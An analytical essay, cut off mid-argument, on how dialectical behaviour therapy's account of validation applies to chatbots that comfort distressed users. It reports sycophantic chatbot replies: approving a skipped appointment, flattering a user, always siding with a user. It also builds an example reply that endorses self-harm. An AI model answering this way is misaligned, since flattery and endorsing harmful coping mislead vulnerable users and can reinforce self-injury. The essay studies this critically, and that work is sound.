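# Validation without change: what dialectical behaviour therapy predicts about sycophantic chatbots and distressed users

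## What is the claim about therapy and chatbots?

The American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for people at high risk of suicide. DBT therapists accept the client as she is while also pressing her to change, two aims that are in tension. They convey acceptance largely through validation, which means telling or showing the client what makes sense about her response. Many people now talk to chatbots such as ChatGPT about their problems, and some clinicians argue that these chatbots keep distressed people stuck because they offer acceptance without pressing for change.

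Jesse Finkelstein and Shireen Rizvi, two psychologists who work with DBT, make this argument in *Therapy Should Be Hard. That's Why AI Can't Replace It* (2026), an essay listed on TIME's *Dr. Shireen Rizvi* page and dated 9 January 2026. They start from a cycle familiar to anyone who treats anxiety. A person in pain avoids whatever hurts, the avoidance brings relief, the relief takes away the reason to change, and the pain comes back. They argue that DBT breaks the cycle because the therapist both validates the client and asks her to change. They write that AI "performs only the acceptance half".

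They offer two patients as evidence. One, with panic disorder, asked ChatGPT whether to go to an appointment that afternoon. It replied, "If you're overwhelmed, it's okay to skip it—be gentle with yourself." The patient felt briefly soothed, then avoided leaving home for two days. The other, with social anxiety, asked whether they were likeable. The reply was that of course they were, along with some words about kindness and intelligence. An hour later the doubts had returned.

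These two cases are anecdotes, and nobody knows what either patient would have done without the chatbot's reply. People with panic disorder skipped appointments long before chatbots existed, and a friend's reassurance wears off too. Therapists also hear a skewed sample, since a person whom ChatGPT talked into keeping an appointment has little reason to mention it. In *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, a therapist describes a similar client, who compulsively asks ChatGPT whether he was wrong to leave his ex. It always tells him he was right, and the relief never lasts. Three cases from clinicians who already hold the theory can show what the problem would look like, but not how common it is or what causes it.

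Finkelstein and Rizvi also have a stake in DBT. They wrote a book of DBT skills together, and Practice of the Practice's *Real Skills for Real Life* introduces Finkelstein as co-founder and chief product officer of TheraHive, a company that teaches those skills. This is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Their essay describes two dangers. The first is that a chatbot could make a crisis worse, which the essay introduces with the suicide of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine, one of the deaths that have led families to sue chatbot companies. The two patients illustrate the second, slower danger, that a person has no dramatic crisis but doesn't get better. The argument from DBT is mainly about this slower harm, which is also much harder to detect.

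### How many people this concerns

In a RAND Corporation survey in the United States, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to chatbots for mental health advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (The Washington Times, 2026). The figure a year earlier was 13.1%, which Finkelstein and Rizvi cite as "one in eight". Most users rated the advice as helpful. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that these ratings may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter users more than the quality of the guidance.

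Reported use is much lower in England. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students, only 2.7% of whom used chatbots for that purpose. Some of the gap may come from the wording, because a teenager who asks ChatGPT about a bad day might not call it mental health support. Distressed people matter most here, though, and they seem more likely to use chatbots this way. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a survey of 584 adults who use generative AI, found that 29.3% had sought emotional support or coping advice from it. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%.

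### Some terms from behaviour therapy

The argument uses a few ordinary-sounding words in a technical sense. *Reinforcement* is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. A toddler puts a bowl on his head and his family laughs, so he does it again the next day. In *negative reinforcement*, a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant, as when a driver fastens a seat belt to silence the warning chime. "Negative" refers to the removal, not to punishment.

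*Maladaptive coping* is a way of dealing with distress that brings quick relief but does longer-term harm. Someone who dreads a bill might leave the envelope unopened, have a calmer evening, and pay a late fee a month later. The relief negatively reinforces the avoidance, so they are likely to leave the next envelope unopened too. Self-harm can work in the same way. In *Rationale for Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, the opening chapter of her skills manual, Linehan (2015) calls self-injury and suicidal behaviour "maladaptive but highly effective" ways of regulating emotion. People who injure themselves often report substantial relief afterwards, so a therapist can't just point out the harm and expect the behaviour to stop.

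*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. For example, a tenant pastes in a furious email to his landlord and asks for feedback, and the chatbot tells him his honesty is admirable. According to Sentio's summary of an American Psychological Association article, the tendency extends to affirming unethical or harmful behaviour. Finkelstein and Rizvi don't use the word, but they describe something similar when they say the models are built to please.

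Both patients might end up stuck, but a chatbot would have contributed in different ways. The panic patient read ChatGPT's reply before skipping the appointment, so the reply worked as permission, and any reinforcement for skipping came from the relief of staying home. The socially anxious patient got the reply after asking the question, so the soothing words could themselves reinforce the asking. Clinicians use the term reassurance-seeking for this habit of repeatedly asking others to confirm that one is safe, right or liked.

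### Why Linehan combined acceptance with change

DBT began as an attempt to apply standard behaviour therapy to highly suicidal people. For the first randomised trial, published in 1991, Linehan's team recruited the most severe cases it could find in local hospitals. Linehan and Wilks (2015) recall in *History of DBT* that federal funding required a psychiatric diagnosis, so the early trials enrolled chronically suicidal people who also had borderline personality disorder (BPD), which involves unstable emotions, relationships and self-image. Clinicians have since used DBT for eating disorders, depression in older adults and other problems, but it was designed for an unusually ill group of clients.

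Linehan arrived at the mixture of acceptance and change by trial and error. She first taught her clients to solve problems, which meant asking them to make very difficult changes in their lives. They found this extremely invalidating, and some lashed out at their therapists while others dropped out. She then shifted the treatment towards warmth and acceptance, but the clients were "equally frustrated" because it wasn't doing enough about their problems. She concluded that she needed both at once.

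The historical basis for the claim about chatbots is thin. Linehan and Wilks recall a clinical phase that came before the trials, and they give no counts or measurements. They report that clients were frustrated during this warm phase, but not that self-harm rose or that clients settled into their old habits. If anything, the clients noticed that something was missing and complained, whereas the panic patient felt soothed, and most of the young Americans who told RAND that they had asked chatbots for advice rated it as helpful. The worry about chatbots therefore depends on the further assumption that acceptance by itself feels good enough that people stop looking for anything else.

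Many clients in the combined treatment found their pain intolerable and could not set it aside while they worked on other goals, so Linehan looked for ways to teach acceptance as a skill. She drew on Zen and Christian contemplative practice because the acceptance-based therapies of the time still used acceptance as a means of change. She developed *radical acceptance*, which means fully acknowledging facts that one can't change at present, and techniques for surviving distress without doing something destructive to reduce it.

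So acceptance in DBT is hard work, which complicates the phrase "acceptance half". A DBT therapist who wanted the panic patient to practise acceptance might have asked them to notice the dread, let it be there, and go to the appointment anyway. ChatGPT's reply instead offered a way out of the dread. It left out a good part of the acceptance in Linehan's treatment, as well as the pressure to change.

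### The theory behind the treatment

Linehan needed to explain how people come to be so overwhelmed by emotion, in a way that would encourage compassion for them. Her *biosocial theory* combines two factors. The first is biological, in that some people react to small triggers, react strongly, and take a long time to calm down. The second is an *invalidating environment*, usually a family, where people treat the child's understandable responses as wrong, trivial or unreal. For example, a child says she is thirsty and is told that she can't be, because she has just had a drink.

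Linehan's manual describes how the two feed each other. Emotions communicate quickly. When a parent dismisses the message, the child repeats it more intensely, and the parent tries harder to suppress it. Eventually the parent often gives in when the child is most upset, which reinforces the escalation. Because the parent gives in only some of the time, the pattern becomes very persistent. Meanwhile, the child never learns to name her feelings, trust them or calm them.

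Linehan doesn't regard all invalidation as harmful, and writes that a certain amount is necessary in raising a child and teaching self-control. Her theory was also a conjecture for a long time. Kiehn and Swales, in an undated overview of DBT, note that Linehan herself emphasised that the theory did not yet have empirical support, and that the value of the treatment did not depend on the theory being correct. The trials tested the treatment rather than the theory, so they are not direct evidence for predictions about chatbots derived from the theory.

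### What a client in DBT receives

In individual therapy, one of the four parts of standard DBT, the therapist works through problems in a fixed order, starting with threats to life, so the client can't steer the session towards something more comfortable. If the client has harmed herself since the last session, they begin with a *chain analysis*, a step-by-step reconstruction of what led to the self-harm, what keeps it going, and which skill might have interrupted it.

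Skills training usually happens in a group and resembles a class, with handouts and homework. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Prada, Perroud and colleagues, 2018) sorts the modules by the two sides of the treatment: mindfulness and distress tolerance teach acceptance, while emotion regulation and interpersonal effectiveness teach change.

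Telephone coaching lets the client call between sessions for help in using those skills. Of the four parts, it is the one a chatbot most resembles, because both are available during a crisis. But coaching has rules about when clients can call. Therapists encourage calls before self-harm. In the version Kiehn and Swales describe, if a client has already injured herself, the therapist makes sure she is safe and then takes no further calls for twenty-four hours, to avoid reinforcing the self-harm.

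The last part is a weekly meeting where the therapists support and correct one another. They need it partly because clients reinforce therapists' behaviour too. Prada and colleagues give the example of a client who becomes very friendly when the therapist doesn't discuss a recent self-injury. A therapist guided by that friendliness would drift into something much like sycophancy, which the team exists partly to prevent.

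### An old objection to validation

People worried that validation might do harm long before chatbots existed, and Linehan was once criticised for it. In *Wounded Healers*, an episode of a psychiatry podcast, Aiken and Newsome (2026) recount that critics accused her of encouraging dangerous behaviour when she told clients that their suicidal thoughts made sense given all they had been through. The critics thought such remarks could reinforce the pathology. Psychoanalysts warned that too much empathy would make borderline patients dependent on the therapist. Aiken and Newsome name none of the critics, so it is hard to say who held the view or on what evidence.

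Linehan took the danger of reinforcement seriously, partly because of her own experience. She spent more than two years in a psychiatric hospital from the age of seventeen, and later suspected that the staff's growing efforts to help had reinforced her suicidal behaviour. Aiken and Newsome reply to the critics that she never relied on validation alone. She also held clients responsible for changing and watched closely what she was rewarding. A DBT therapist may find a client's despair entirely understandable but, as Kiehn and Swales put it, never agrees that suicide is the solution. If that is the right defence of DBT, it doesn't apply to a chatbot that only validates.

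### What would have to be true

Finkelstein and Rizvi's argument depends on several claims, any of which could be wrong. They assume that the replies their patients got were validation, which is not obvious, because telling someone that it's fine to skip an appointment approves an action, and Linehan's full definition of validation is stricter than the everyday word. They also assume that validation by itself leaves harmful coping in place or strengthens it. If it does, there should be a mechanism, and the effect should be visible in therapy, where researchers can compare therapists who only validate with therapists who also push for change. The success of DBT doesn't show that validation alone is harmful, because a treatment can work as a whole without half of it being harmful on its own. Prada and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to tell which parts of DBT produce its benefits.

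The remaining claims are about chatbots and their users. Researchers can measure whether chatbots validate distressed people and ask nothing of them by sending the chatbots messages like those distressed users send and coding the replies. The effect on users is a separate question, and feeling better after a conversation doesn't answer it. Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026) make this distinction in the title of their paper, *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*. A chatbot that only validates might still be harmless to someone who gets the pressure to change from elsewhere. Nearly all of the English students who used chatbots for support were also getting help from friends, family or professionals.

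## What counts as validation, and is a sycophantic reply an example of it?

Linehan gave her fullest account of validation in "Validation and Psychotherapy", a chapter in *Empathy Reconsidered* (1997). She starts from the ordinary use of "valid" to describe a well-grounded argument or a method that suits its purpose. On her account, a therapist validates by acknowledging something that was already valid in the client's response. The therapist can't make a belief true or a plan wise by being warm about it.

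Validation differs from empathy, which means understanding how the world looks to the client. A therapist needs empathy in order to validate, but she may understand exactly why a client thinks the neighbours are plotting against him and still conclude that they aren't. To validate, she must also judge that some part of his response makes sense and communicate that judgement to him.

Praise is further from validation than agreement is. Suppose a student says that her presentation went badly, and it did. "I'm sure you were brilliant" is kind, but it contradicts her accurate judgement. "Yes, you lost the thread in the middle, and that's a horrible feeling" validates her without flattering her. Validating a belief because the facts support it does mean agreeing with it, but a therapist can validate a client's anger at her sister without agreeing that the sister is a thief.

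Linehan also distinguishes validating someone in words from validating her in action. If a walker says that her boot is rubbing her heel raw, a companion who answers "that must hurt" and keeps walking has done little for her. Stopping to find a plaster treats the complaint as true. Linehan's frustrated clients in the early, warm phase may have had therapists who responded like that companion. Helping someone change a bad situation can validate her, so acceptance and change are less separate in DBT than the phrase "acceptance half" suggests.

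### Valid in what sense?

To apply Linehan's test, the therapist picks out one response, such as a feeling, thought, urge or action, and looks at its antecedents (what came before it) and its consequences. For the antecedents, she checks whether the response fits the facts of the present situation. If it doesn't, she checks whether it follows from the client's history, including what the client has learned and how her body reacts. For the consequences, the therapist checks whether the response helps the client reach her ultimate goals, meaning what the client wants from her life rather than in the moment.

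The answers can differ. A man who was bitten by a dog as a child crosses the road to avoid a sleepy old spaniel. His fear fits his history but not the facts about the spaniel. If his daughter has just bought a puppy and he wants to visit her, avoiding dogs doesn't serve his goals either. A response based on a false belief can still serve a person's goals, as when a student misreads the timetable, thinks her exam is tomorrow and spends the evening revising.

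Self-harm often follows from a person's history, but Linehan counts it as invalid because, even if it brings relief, it works against the life the client wants. Making that judgment requires knowing the client's goals, which a DBT therapist discusses with her at the start of treatment. A chatbot may know only what the user's message says about their goals.

Linehan concludes that every behaviour is valid in some sense and that none is valid in every sense. The first claim is easy to defend, because everything people do has causes, and anyone who knew all of them would find the behaviour intelligible. But this kind of validity doesn't count for much, since a stalker's behaviour has it too. The second claim is harder to accept literally, because it is hard to see what is invalid about crying at a friend's funeral. It seems more useful as advice to therapists to consider looking again when they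 find a client entirely reasonable.

Everything "makes sense" in that it has causes, so a listener can easily mistake an explanation for permission. Linehan uses the phrase *validating the invalid* for endorsing a belief that the facts don't justify or an action that doesn't serve the person's goals. In the remark about suicidal thoughts that her critics objected to, as Aiken and Newsome give it, the therapist specifies both the response (having the thoughts) and the sense in which it is valid (what the client has been through). If the therapist said only that the thoughts made sense, the client would have to guess whether she meant that they came from past experiences or that they were right.

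### The six levels

Linehan describes six levels of validation, which generally build on one another. Imagine a client who dreads a staff meeting because her manager mocked her figures at the last one. Her therapist could validate her at each level:

1. She pays attention, without deciding in advance what the client means. "What did he say after that?"
2. She reflects back what the client has told her, accurately and without judging it. "So you've been dreading Thursday ever since he laughed at your figures."
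3. She puts into words something the client hasn't said, and leaves room for correction. "I wonder if you felt ashamed as well as angry."
4. She explains the response by the client's history or biology. "Your father used to mock you at dinner, so it makes sense that teasing frightens you."
5. She points out that the response is reasonable in the present circumstances. "Most people would dread the next meeting if their manager had mocked them in front of everyone."
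6. She treats the client as a capable equal, which Linehan calls *radical genuineness*. "I think you can stand up to him. I also think two of your figures were wrong, so let's fix those first."

Linehan counts paying attention as a level of validation, and in the training video *Levels of Validation* she tells therapists that they can't really validate anyone without it. Paying attention and reflecting back are close to what most people would call empathy. The later levels also require the therapist to take a position on what is valid and why.

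It matters whether the therapist validates the client's fear by pointing to her history or to the present situation. If the manager mocked the client, tracing her fear to her father makes her accurate reading of the manager sound like a symptom. If he only asked an awkward question, "most people would dread it" may be false, and the honest response is to point to her history. In *Validation*, a chapter on using DBT skills more widely, Bell writes that the most effective level of validation is the one that fits the situation and the goals of the therapy. Bell adds that clinicians can also validate misappraisals and problematic thinking, but that this is trickier and they must do it in quite different ways.

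A flatterer fails most clearly at the level of validation Linehan calls radical genuineness. A therapist working at this level tells a client unwelcome things because she thinks the client can take them, whereas someone who only soothes the client treats her as fragile. A chatbot probably cannot be genuine in Linehan's sense, but its developers can train it to be candid, and candour is the part of genuineness that a sycophantic reply most obviously lacks.

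### A friend who doesn't reply

Ruth texts her close friend Joan on Friday about a terrible week. When Ruth was a child, her mother would stop speaking to her for days, so she learned that silence meant rejection. By Saturday night Joan hasn't answered. Ruth injures herself and feels calmer. On Sunday she tells a chatbot about her mother, and says that Joan has abandoned her, that hurting herself helped, and that she is about to block Joan's number.

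Ruth might describe all of this as "feeling abandoned", but that phrase mixes a feeling with a claim about what Joan has done. Linehan's test gives different results for each part.

| Part of Ruth's response | Does it fit the facts? | Does it fit her history? | Does it serve her goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling: hurt and worry | Yes | Yes | It can, if she seeks support |
| Interpretation: "Joan has abandoned me" | Not on the evidence so far | Yes | Probably not |
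| Urge: to hurt herself, or to block Joan | No | Yes | Depends on what she does with it |
| Act: hurting herself | No | Yes | No |
| Act: blocking Joan | Not yet | Yes | Not if she wants to keep the friend |

Ruth's hurt is the easiest part to validate. She told a close friend that she was struggling and heard nothing for two days, which would hurt most people. If the hurt has grown into panic, a therapist could validate the feeling by pointing to what happened, and its intensity by pointing to her childhood, which helps to explain it.

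Ruth's interpretation of Joan's silence is a prediction based on old evidence. In her mother's house, silence did mean rejection, and a therapist can validate how Ruth came to expect it. But Joan may be ill, busy or without her phone, or she may have dropped Ruth. Nobody in the conversation knows yet, so a chatbot that confirms Ruth's interpretation is guessing.

Ruth and her therapist need to separate urges from acts because Ruth can have an urge without acting on it. The therapist can tell her that wanting to hurt herself makes sense, given that self-harm has brought relief before, and also ask her not to do it. That would be much harder if they treated the urge and the act as one event.

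Self-harm is invalid because of its consequences, whatever Joan has done. Blocking Joan is less clearly invalid. If Joan had spent years ridiculing Ruth, ending the friendship might be a good decision. Here it seems invalid because Ruth would be ending a friendship she values over one unanswered message, when she is most upset. Someone advising her would have to ask about the friendship before judging.

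### Four replies to Ruth

The chatbot could answer her in very different ways.

- An invalidating reply: "It's been two days. You're being dramatic, and hurting yourself over a text message is ridiculous."
- A reply that only validates: "You told a close friend you were struggling and heard nothing back. Of course you're hurt. After your mother's silences, it must be frightening too."
- A sycophantic reply: "You deserve so much better. Joan has shown you who she is, and blocking her is a healthy boundary. You did what you needed to do last night, so don't feel bad about it."
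- A validating reply with a change goal: "Of course you're hurt. You told a close friend you were struggling and heard nothing back. But we don't know why, so please don't block her tonight. I'm more concerned that you hurt yourself. Are you safe right now, and who could be with you this evening?"

The invalidating reply contains some truth. Two days isn't very long, and self-harm won't bring Joan back. But the reply dismisses the hurt, which was valid, along with the self-harm.

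Everything in the reply that only validates would pass Linehan's test. Its fault is that it doesn't mention the injury, which a DBT therapist would turn to first, or the plan to block Joan. This silence could be read as a kind of approval, because Ruth has disclosed that she hurt herself and the conversation has carried on as if she had said nothing unusual. Linehan's point about validating through action supports that reading, since people also learn what others think of their behaviour from how others respond to it. Another user might take the same silence as tact, though, so the line between saying nothing about harmful coping and approving of it isn't sharp.

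The sycophantic reply endorses the interpretation and both acts. It barely mentions the hurt, which most deserved validation. It also pushes for change, since it encourages Ruth to end a friendship. Adding better advice wouldn't fix it. "You did what you needed to do last night, and tomorrow you could try a breathing exercise" has a change goal but still endorses the self-harm. Linehan rejects validating what is invalid, whatever accompanies it.

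A DBT therapist might say something that sounds similar: "It makes sense that you hurt yourself, because it has stopped the pain before. It's also keeping you from the life you want." She validates the act in light of its history but rejects it because of its consequences. "It makes sense that you did it" explains the act, while "you did what you needed to do" justifies it. A distressed person could miss this small difference in wording, so the therapist states the consequences aloud. Even "don't feel bad about it" is partly defensible, because a therapist may well want to reduce a client's shame, but she would do so without treating the injury as a reasonable solution.

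### What researchers mean by social sycophancy

Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a user's factual error, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. Ruth's message contains no such plain error. To cover cases like hers, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines *social sycophancy* as the excessive preservation of a user's *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in an interaction. People want others to approve of them (positive face) and not to impose on them or correct them (negative face).

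A chatbot can therefore be sycophantic by affirming the user or by not challenging them. Ryu, Kim and colleagues call these active and passive face-saving in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, a study in which 31 people talked through moral dilemmas with an AI. Agreeing that Joan is a bad friend would be active, while comforting Ruth without mentioning her plan would be passive. The reply to Ruth comes close to what clinicians mean by validation without change.

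But preserving face is different from validating. Suppose Ruth had ignored Joan's messages for a month and now felt guilty. A therapist who told her the guilt was justified would validate the feeling but damage her self-image. If a chatbot instead told her she had nothing to feel guilty about, it would save her face while invalidating an accurate emotion.

*ELEPHANT* is also the name of the team's benchmark, a standard set of prompts with a method for scoring replies. It covers four kinds of social sycophancy, which Cheng and colleagues offer as a starting point rather than a complete list.

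*Validation sycophancy* means validating the user's emotions and perspective even when this is harmful. Their example is "You're right to feel this way". *Indirectness sycophancy* means hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance. With Ruth, a chatbot might list several things she could consider but never ask her not to hurt herself.

*Framing sycophancy* means accepting a doubtful premise. To test for it, Cheng and colleagues collected 3,777 statements from a Reddit advice forum, including "I think my partner doesn't care about me", which is much like Ruth's belief about Joan. One user wrote about having a "psycho girlfriend". The researchers' example of a good reply called the situation stressful, then suggested looking at specific behaviours instead of labels. This separates the feeling from the interpretation, as Linehan wants, although the researchers took their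 theory from Goffman, not from her.

*Moral sycophancy* means siding with whichever party to a conflict is using the chatbot. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite each conflict from the other person's side. They checked whether a chatbot cleared each party of wrongdoing when given that party's version. A morally sycophantic chatbot would tell Ruth that she was right to block Joan and tell Joan that she was right to ignore Ruth. This concept doesn't help much with self-harm, which needn't involve a dispute.

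The team used the same two-sided check for validation, but Linehan's view would differ here. If Ruth is hurt and Joan is exhausted, a therapist could validate both feelings without contradicting herself, but she would have more trouble telling both of them that they had done nothing wrong.

### Why a high validation score is ambiguous

To score the first three kinds, the researchers have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark each behaviour as present or absent in a chatbot's reply. They do the same for a human answer to the same question, subtract one from the other, and average over all the questions. If a chatbot offered emotional validation on eight questions out of ten and people did so on three, it would score 0.5. For these questions, "excessive" therefore means more than people do, and by that standard the chatbots they tested validate users far too much. (For the advice-forum statements,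 which had no human answers, the researchers assumed a baseline of one half.)

The people in the comparison were giving crowdsourced advice, not therapy, so a good DBT therapist might get a high score too. The score also doesn't show whether the comfort was for the user's hurt or for how she dealt with it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that whether validation is appropriate depends heavily on context, and they leave open how a model should ideally behave.

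An example from *Social Sycophancy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, shows the difficulty. Someone asks how not to overthink when people don't text back. The human answer suggests remembering all the times you couldn't reply yourself. GPT-4o's answer calls the anxiety "completely understandable" and adds that "it's natural to seek reassurance". The researchers class only GPT-4o's answer as sycophantic.

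Linehan would probably think both answers lack something. The human answer offers a sensible way to question the interpretation but doesn't acknowledge the feeling. The remark about anxiety is ordinary level 5 validation. The remark about reassurance is more doubtful, because it concerns a way of coping rather than a feeling, and someone who already checks with friends ten times a day could take it as encouragement.

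The earlier version also counted "indirect action" as sycophantic, meaning a reply that suggested only coping or thinking when the user needed to change her situation. The criticism is fair when a chatbot tells someone to breathe and she should leave a toxic relationship. But helping someone breathe through an urge to self-harm is a standard part of DBT, and a rater could easily mark that as indirect action too. The 2026 version doesn't include this category.

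Here is roughly how the 2026 definitions apply to the four replies to Ruth, though raters could disagree about some of the results. Moral sycophancy is not included because the test for it needs both sides of the story.

| Reply to Ruth | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Linehan's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidating | Absent | Absent | Absent | Dismisses a valid feeling |
| Only validates | Present | Present | Present | Valid, but asks for no change |
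| Sycophantic | Present | Absent | Present | Validates the invalid |
| Validates with a change goal | Present | Absent | Absent | Valid, and asks for change |

The invalidating reply is marked down least often, and the reply that only validates is marked down more often than the one that approves of self-harm. This isn't really a fault in the benchmark, which Cheng and colleagues built for everyday advice, but it means that a high validation rate alone can't show that a chatbot approves of harmful coping. The framing marks are more informative, because the reply with a change goal validates Ruth and still questions what she believes about Joan.

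Other researchers continue to use these categories. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) scores all four, comparing replies from chatbots' ordinary interfaces with those the same models give when software calls them directly. It reports the share of replies that show each behaviour, without subtracting a human rate. Its validation prompts come from people whom Reddit readers had judged at fault. A reply that told such a person "I can see why you were angry, but you owe her an apology" could count towards the validation rate, even though it challenges what the person did.

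Specialists also disagree about where sycophancy begins. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Open flattery and similar behaviours directed at the user as a person averaged 1.15. Subtler behaviours, such as a deferential tone or leaving out feedback that might hurt, averaged only 0.14, close to neutral. Yet leaving out unwelcome feedback is much of what worries the clinicians. Only five of the 70 papers covered the category that includes comforting a user and avoiding uncomfortable feedback, compared with 44 that covered open agreement with checkable errors.

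Ye and colleagues also quote a rule that OpenAI added to its guidelines for model behaviour in October 2025. Under this rule, the assistant should affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress. The rule fits the first two rows of Ruth's table, where the feeling is valid and the interpretation is doubtful. It doesn't cover a user whose belief is correct but whose way of coping is harmful. For example, Ruth might be right that Joan has ended the friendship, but hurting herself would still be bad for her.

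### The patients who started the argument

Finkelstein and Rizvi's patient with panic disorder had that kind of problem. The patient felt overwhelmed, and ChatGPT could have said that the dread made sense. Instead, it said that skipping the appointment was okay. If the patient wanted to get better and the appointment mattered for that, ChatGPT was validating the invalid, and it would still have been doing so if it had also suggested a way to face the next appointment.

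The patient who asked whether they were likeable got praise, which isn't validation either. A validating reply might have said that it is painful to keep wondering what people think of you, and that someone who has been lonely for a long time could easily start to do so. The client who kept asking about his ex got agreement from a chatbot that had only his side of the story.

So "validation without change" doesn't describe any of the three cases very well. It would describe a chatbot that told the panic patient how frightening the afternoon must seem and stopped there. The chatbot would have said nothing false and approved of nothing harmful, so an objection to its reply has to rest on what happens to people who are comforted like this but not pushed to change.

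## Why would acceptance without change make coping worse, and do the reasons apply to a chatbot?

People who warn against comfort without pressure to change tend to conflate three arguments. The frustration argument, which is Linehan's own, is that understanding without help feels invalidating to someone in unbearable pain, who then withdraws from the helper or attacks her. Behaviour therapists add the reinforcement argument, that warmth after self-harm or relief after avoidance reinforces the behaviour. The skills argument is that someone whom others always soothe may never learn another way to cope.

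If the frustration argument is right, the comforted person feels worse and leaves, but if either of the other two arguments is right, she feels better and carries on as before. Evidence that users like being comforted by a chatbot therefore counts against the frustration argument but is compatible with the other two.

### When understanding feels like a refusal to help

Suppose a man rings a plumber because water is coming through his ceiling, and the plumber only says how upsetting that must be. The man will soon stop feeling understood, because anyone who grasped the problem would ask where the stopcock is. He will conclude that the plumber either doesn't believe him or can't help.

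Linehan's frustrated clients may have reasoned in much the same way. Brown explains in *The Behavioral Treatment of Self-Mutilation* that DBT therapists assume their clients' lives are unbearable as they stand, which is why they put so much weight on change. A therapist who tells such a client only that her pain makes sense has agreed that her life is unbearable without helping her change it. Lawson and Farquharson (2025), in *First do no harm*, add that the emphasis on acceptance left some of Linehan's clients hopeless, which is more serious than frustration. Linehan's biosocial theory suggests that such a client might then repeat her message more intensely, as people tend to do when it has had no effect.

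These reasons mostly don't apply to someone who opens ChatGPT to complain about a bad day at work. He can bear his life and didn't ask for a solution, so sympathy won't insult him. They apply better to Ruth when she writes that she can't stand this any more and the chatbot replies with a third paragraph about how valid her feelings are.

But Ruth can close the app, whereas a client who walks out on a therapist may lose a place she waited months for. If the frustration argument is right, many of the people a chatbot failed in this way would stop using it, and surveys of regular users would miss them. The danger is that Ruth decides nobody can help and never goes to a person who could. That would be serious, but it is nearly the opposite of what Finkelstein and Rizvi describe, since their panic patient felt soothed.

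One experiment did find a chatbot that behaved rather like the plumber. In Sentio University's *New Sentio Research*, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one after another, to an open-source model called OLMo-2-32b. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. But it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of its 829 replies, and was about one-sixth as likely to do so at the seventh disclosure as at the first. Sentio University suggests that a real user might take this as rejection, but the study couldn't test that because the clients were fictional.

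### Relief and warmth as rewards

The reinforcement argument covers two different rewards. Self-harm and avoidance produce relief by themselves, while warmth has to come from somebody else.

The evidence for relief is fairly good, although most of it is self-report. Brown describes a sample of 63 people with borderline personality disorder who had injured themselves or attempted suicide; 92% said they had meant to relieve negative emotions. In other studies, between 80% and 94% of people who injured themselves reported relief afterwards. One study found that only 40% had injured themselves in order to feel better, but 69% did feel better. Reinforcement doesn't depend on intent, so relief could also strengthen the habit in people who weren't seeking it.

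The argument that warmth can reinforce self-injury is more speculative. Brown writes that many clients have learned that self-injury is one of the few reliable ways to get validation or help. A therapist who sees a client as fragile will often soothe her more after she injures herself, which may make her more likely to do it again. Linehan suspected that hospital staff had reinforced her own self-injury in this way.

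But Brown also cites research in which clinicians mostly explained overdoses and similar acts as hostile attempts to influence other people, while the patients seldom gave that reason. Patients may not notice what rewards them, and clinicians may see manipulation when patients are only in pain. Diary studies that track self-harm and support from day to day are a better test than interviews, which can't settle this.

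### How DBT therapists manage consequences

A DBT therapist tries to find out which reward is sustaining a behaviour before trying to change it. In a chain analysis, she first establishes whether the client meant to die. With Ruth, the chain would then run from Friday's text through Joan's silence to the injury on Saturday night, the calm that followed, and the chatbot's kind reply on Sunday. The calm and the reply are both possible rewards, but the calm is more likely because it came at once. If so, Ruth needs another way to get calm, and cooler responses from her listeners won't help much. If the kind reply matters more, her listeners should change when they offer kindness.

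Clients fill in a *diary card* every week, so the therapist doesn't depend on Ruth's memory for this. They record injuries, urges, drug use, general misery and any skills they tried, and the therapist uses the card to set the agenda. Brown remarks that repeated chain analyses are sometimes unpleasant enough to reduce self-injury without any further treatment.

The twenty-four-hour rule on phone calls withholds warmth after self-harm, but this can do harm. Lawson and Farquharson interviewed eight people who had received DBT and seven who had delivered it, all of whom had experienced or seen negative effects. A client they call Sophie took the wait as "a rejection" and said that it escalated her self-injury. Behaviour analysts might call this an *extinction burst*, a temporary increase when an expected reward stops coming. But that explanation requires the self-injury to fall later, and Sophie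 doesn't report that it did. She may simply have got worse because her therapists sent her away when she was distressed. Another client said staff had used rewards to blackmail her. These interviews can't show how common such experiences are, since Lawson and Farquharson recruited people who had them, but they are a reason not to assume that coldness after self-harm is safe.

Linehan also asks therapists to observe their own limits, which means noticing what they can put up with and saying so before they become resentful. A therapist might take calls until ten at night and no later. This protects her and makes her more predictable. An exhausted therapist may ignore three calls and answer the fourth because it sounds desperate, which rewards the client for sounding that way.

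Finally, therapists try to make warmth follow skilful behaviour. If Ruth reports that she wanted to cut herself but went to a neighbour's instead, her therapist can be openly delighted. To avoid rewarding self-injury with kindness, Brown suggests that the therapist either make kindness depend on coping well or offer so much of it beforehand that an injury brings little more. The second option matters for chatbots because they already provide plenty of kindness.

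### How much extra warmth does self-harm bring?

Whether warmth rewards self-harm depends on how much of it a person would have had anyway. *Contingency* measures the difference:

Contingency = P(warmth given self-harm) − P(warmth without self-harm)

Here P means probability. The figures below are invented to show how the sum works, and nobody has measured them.

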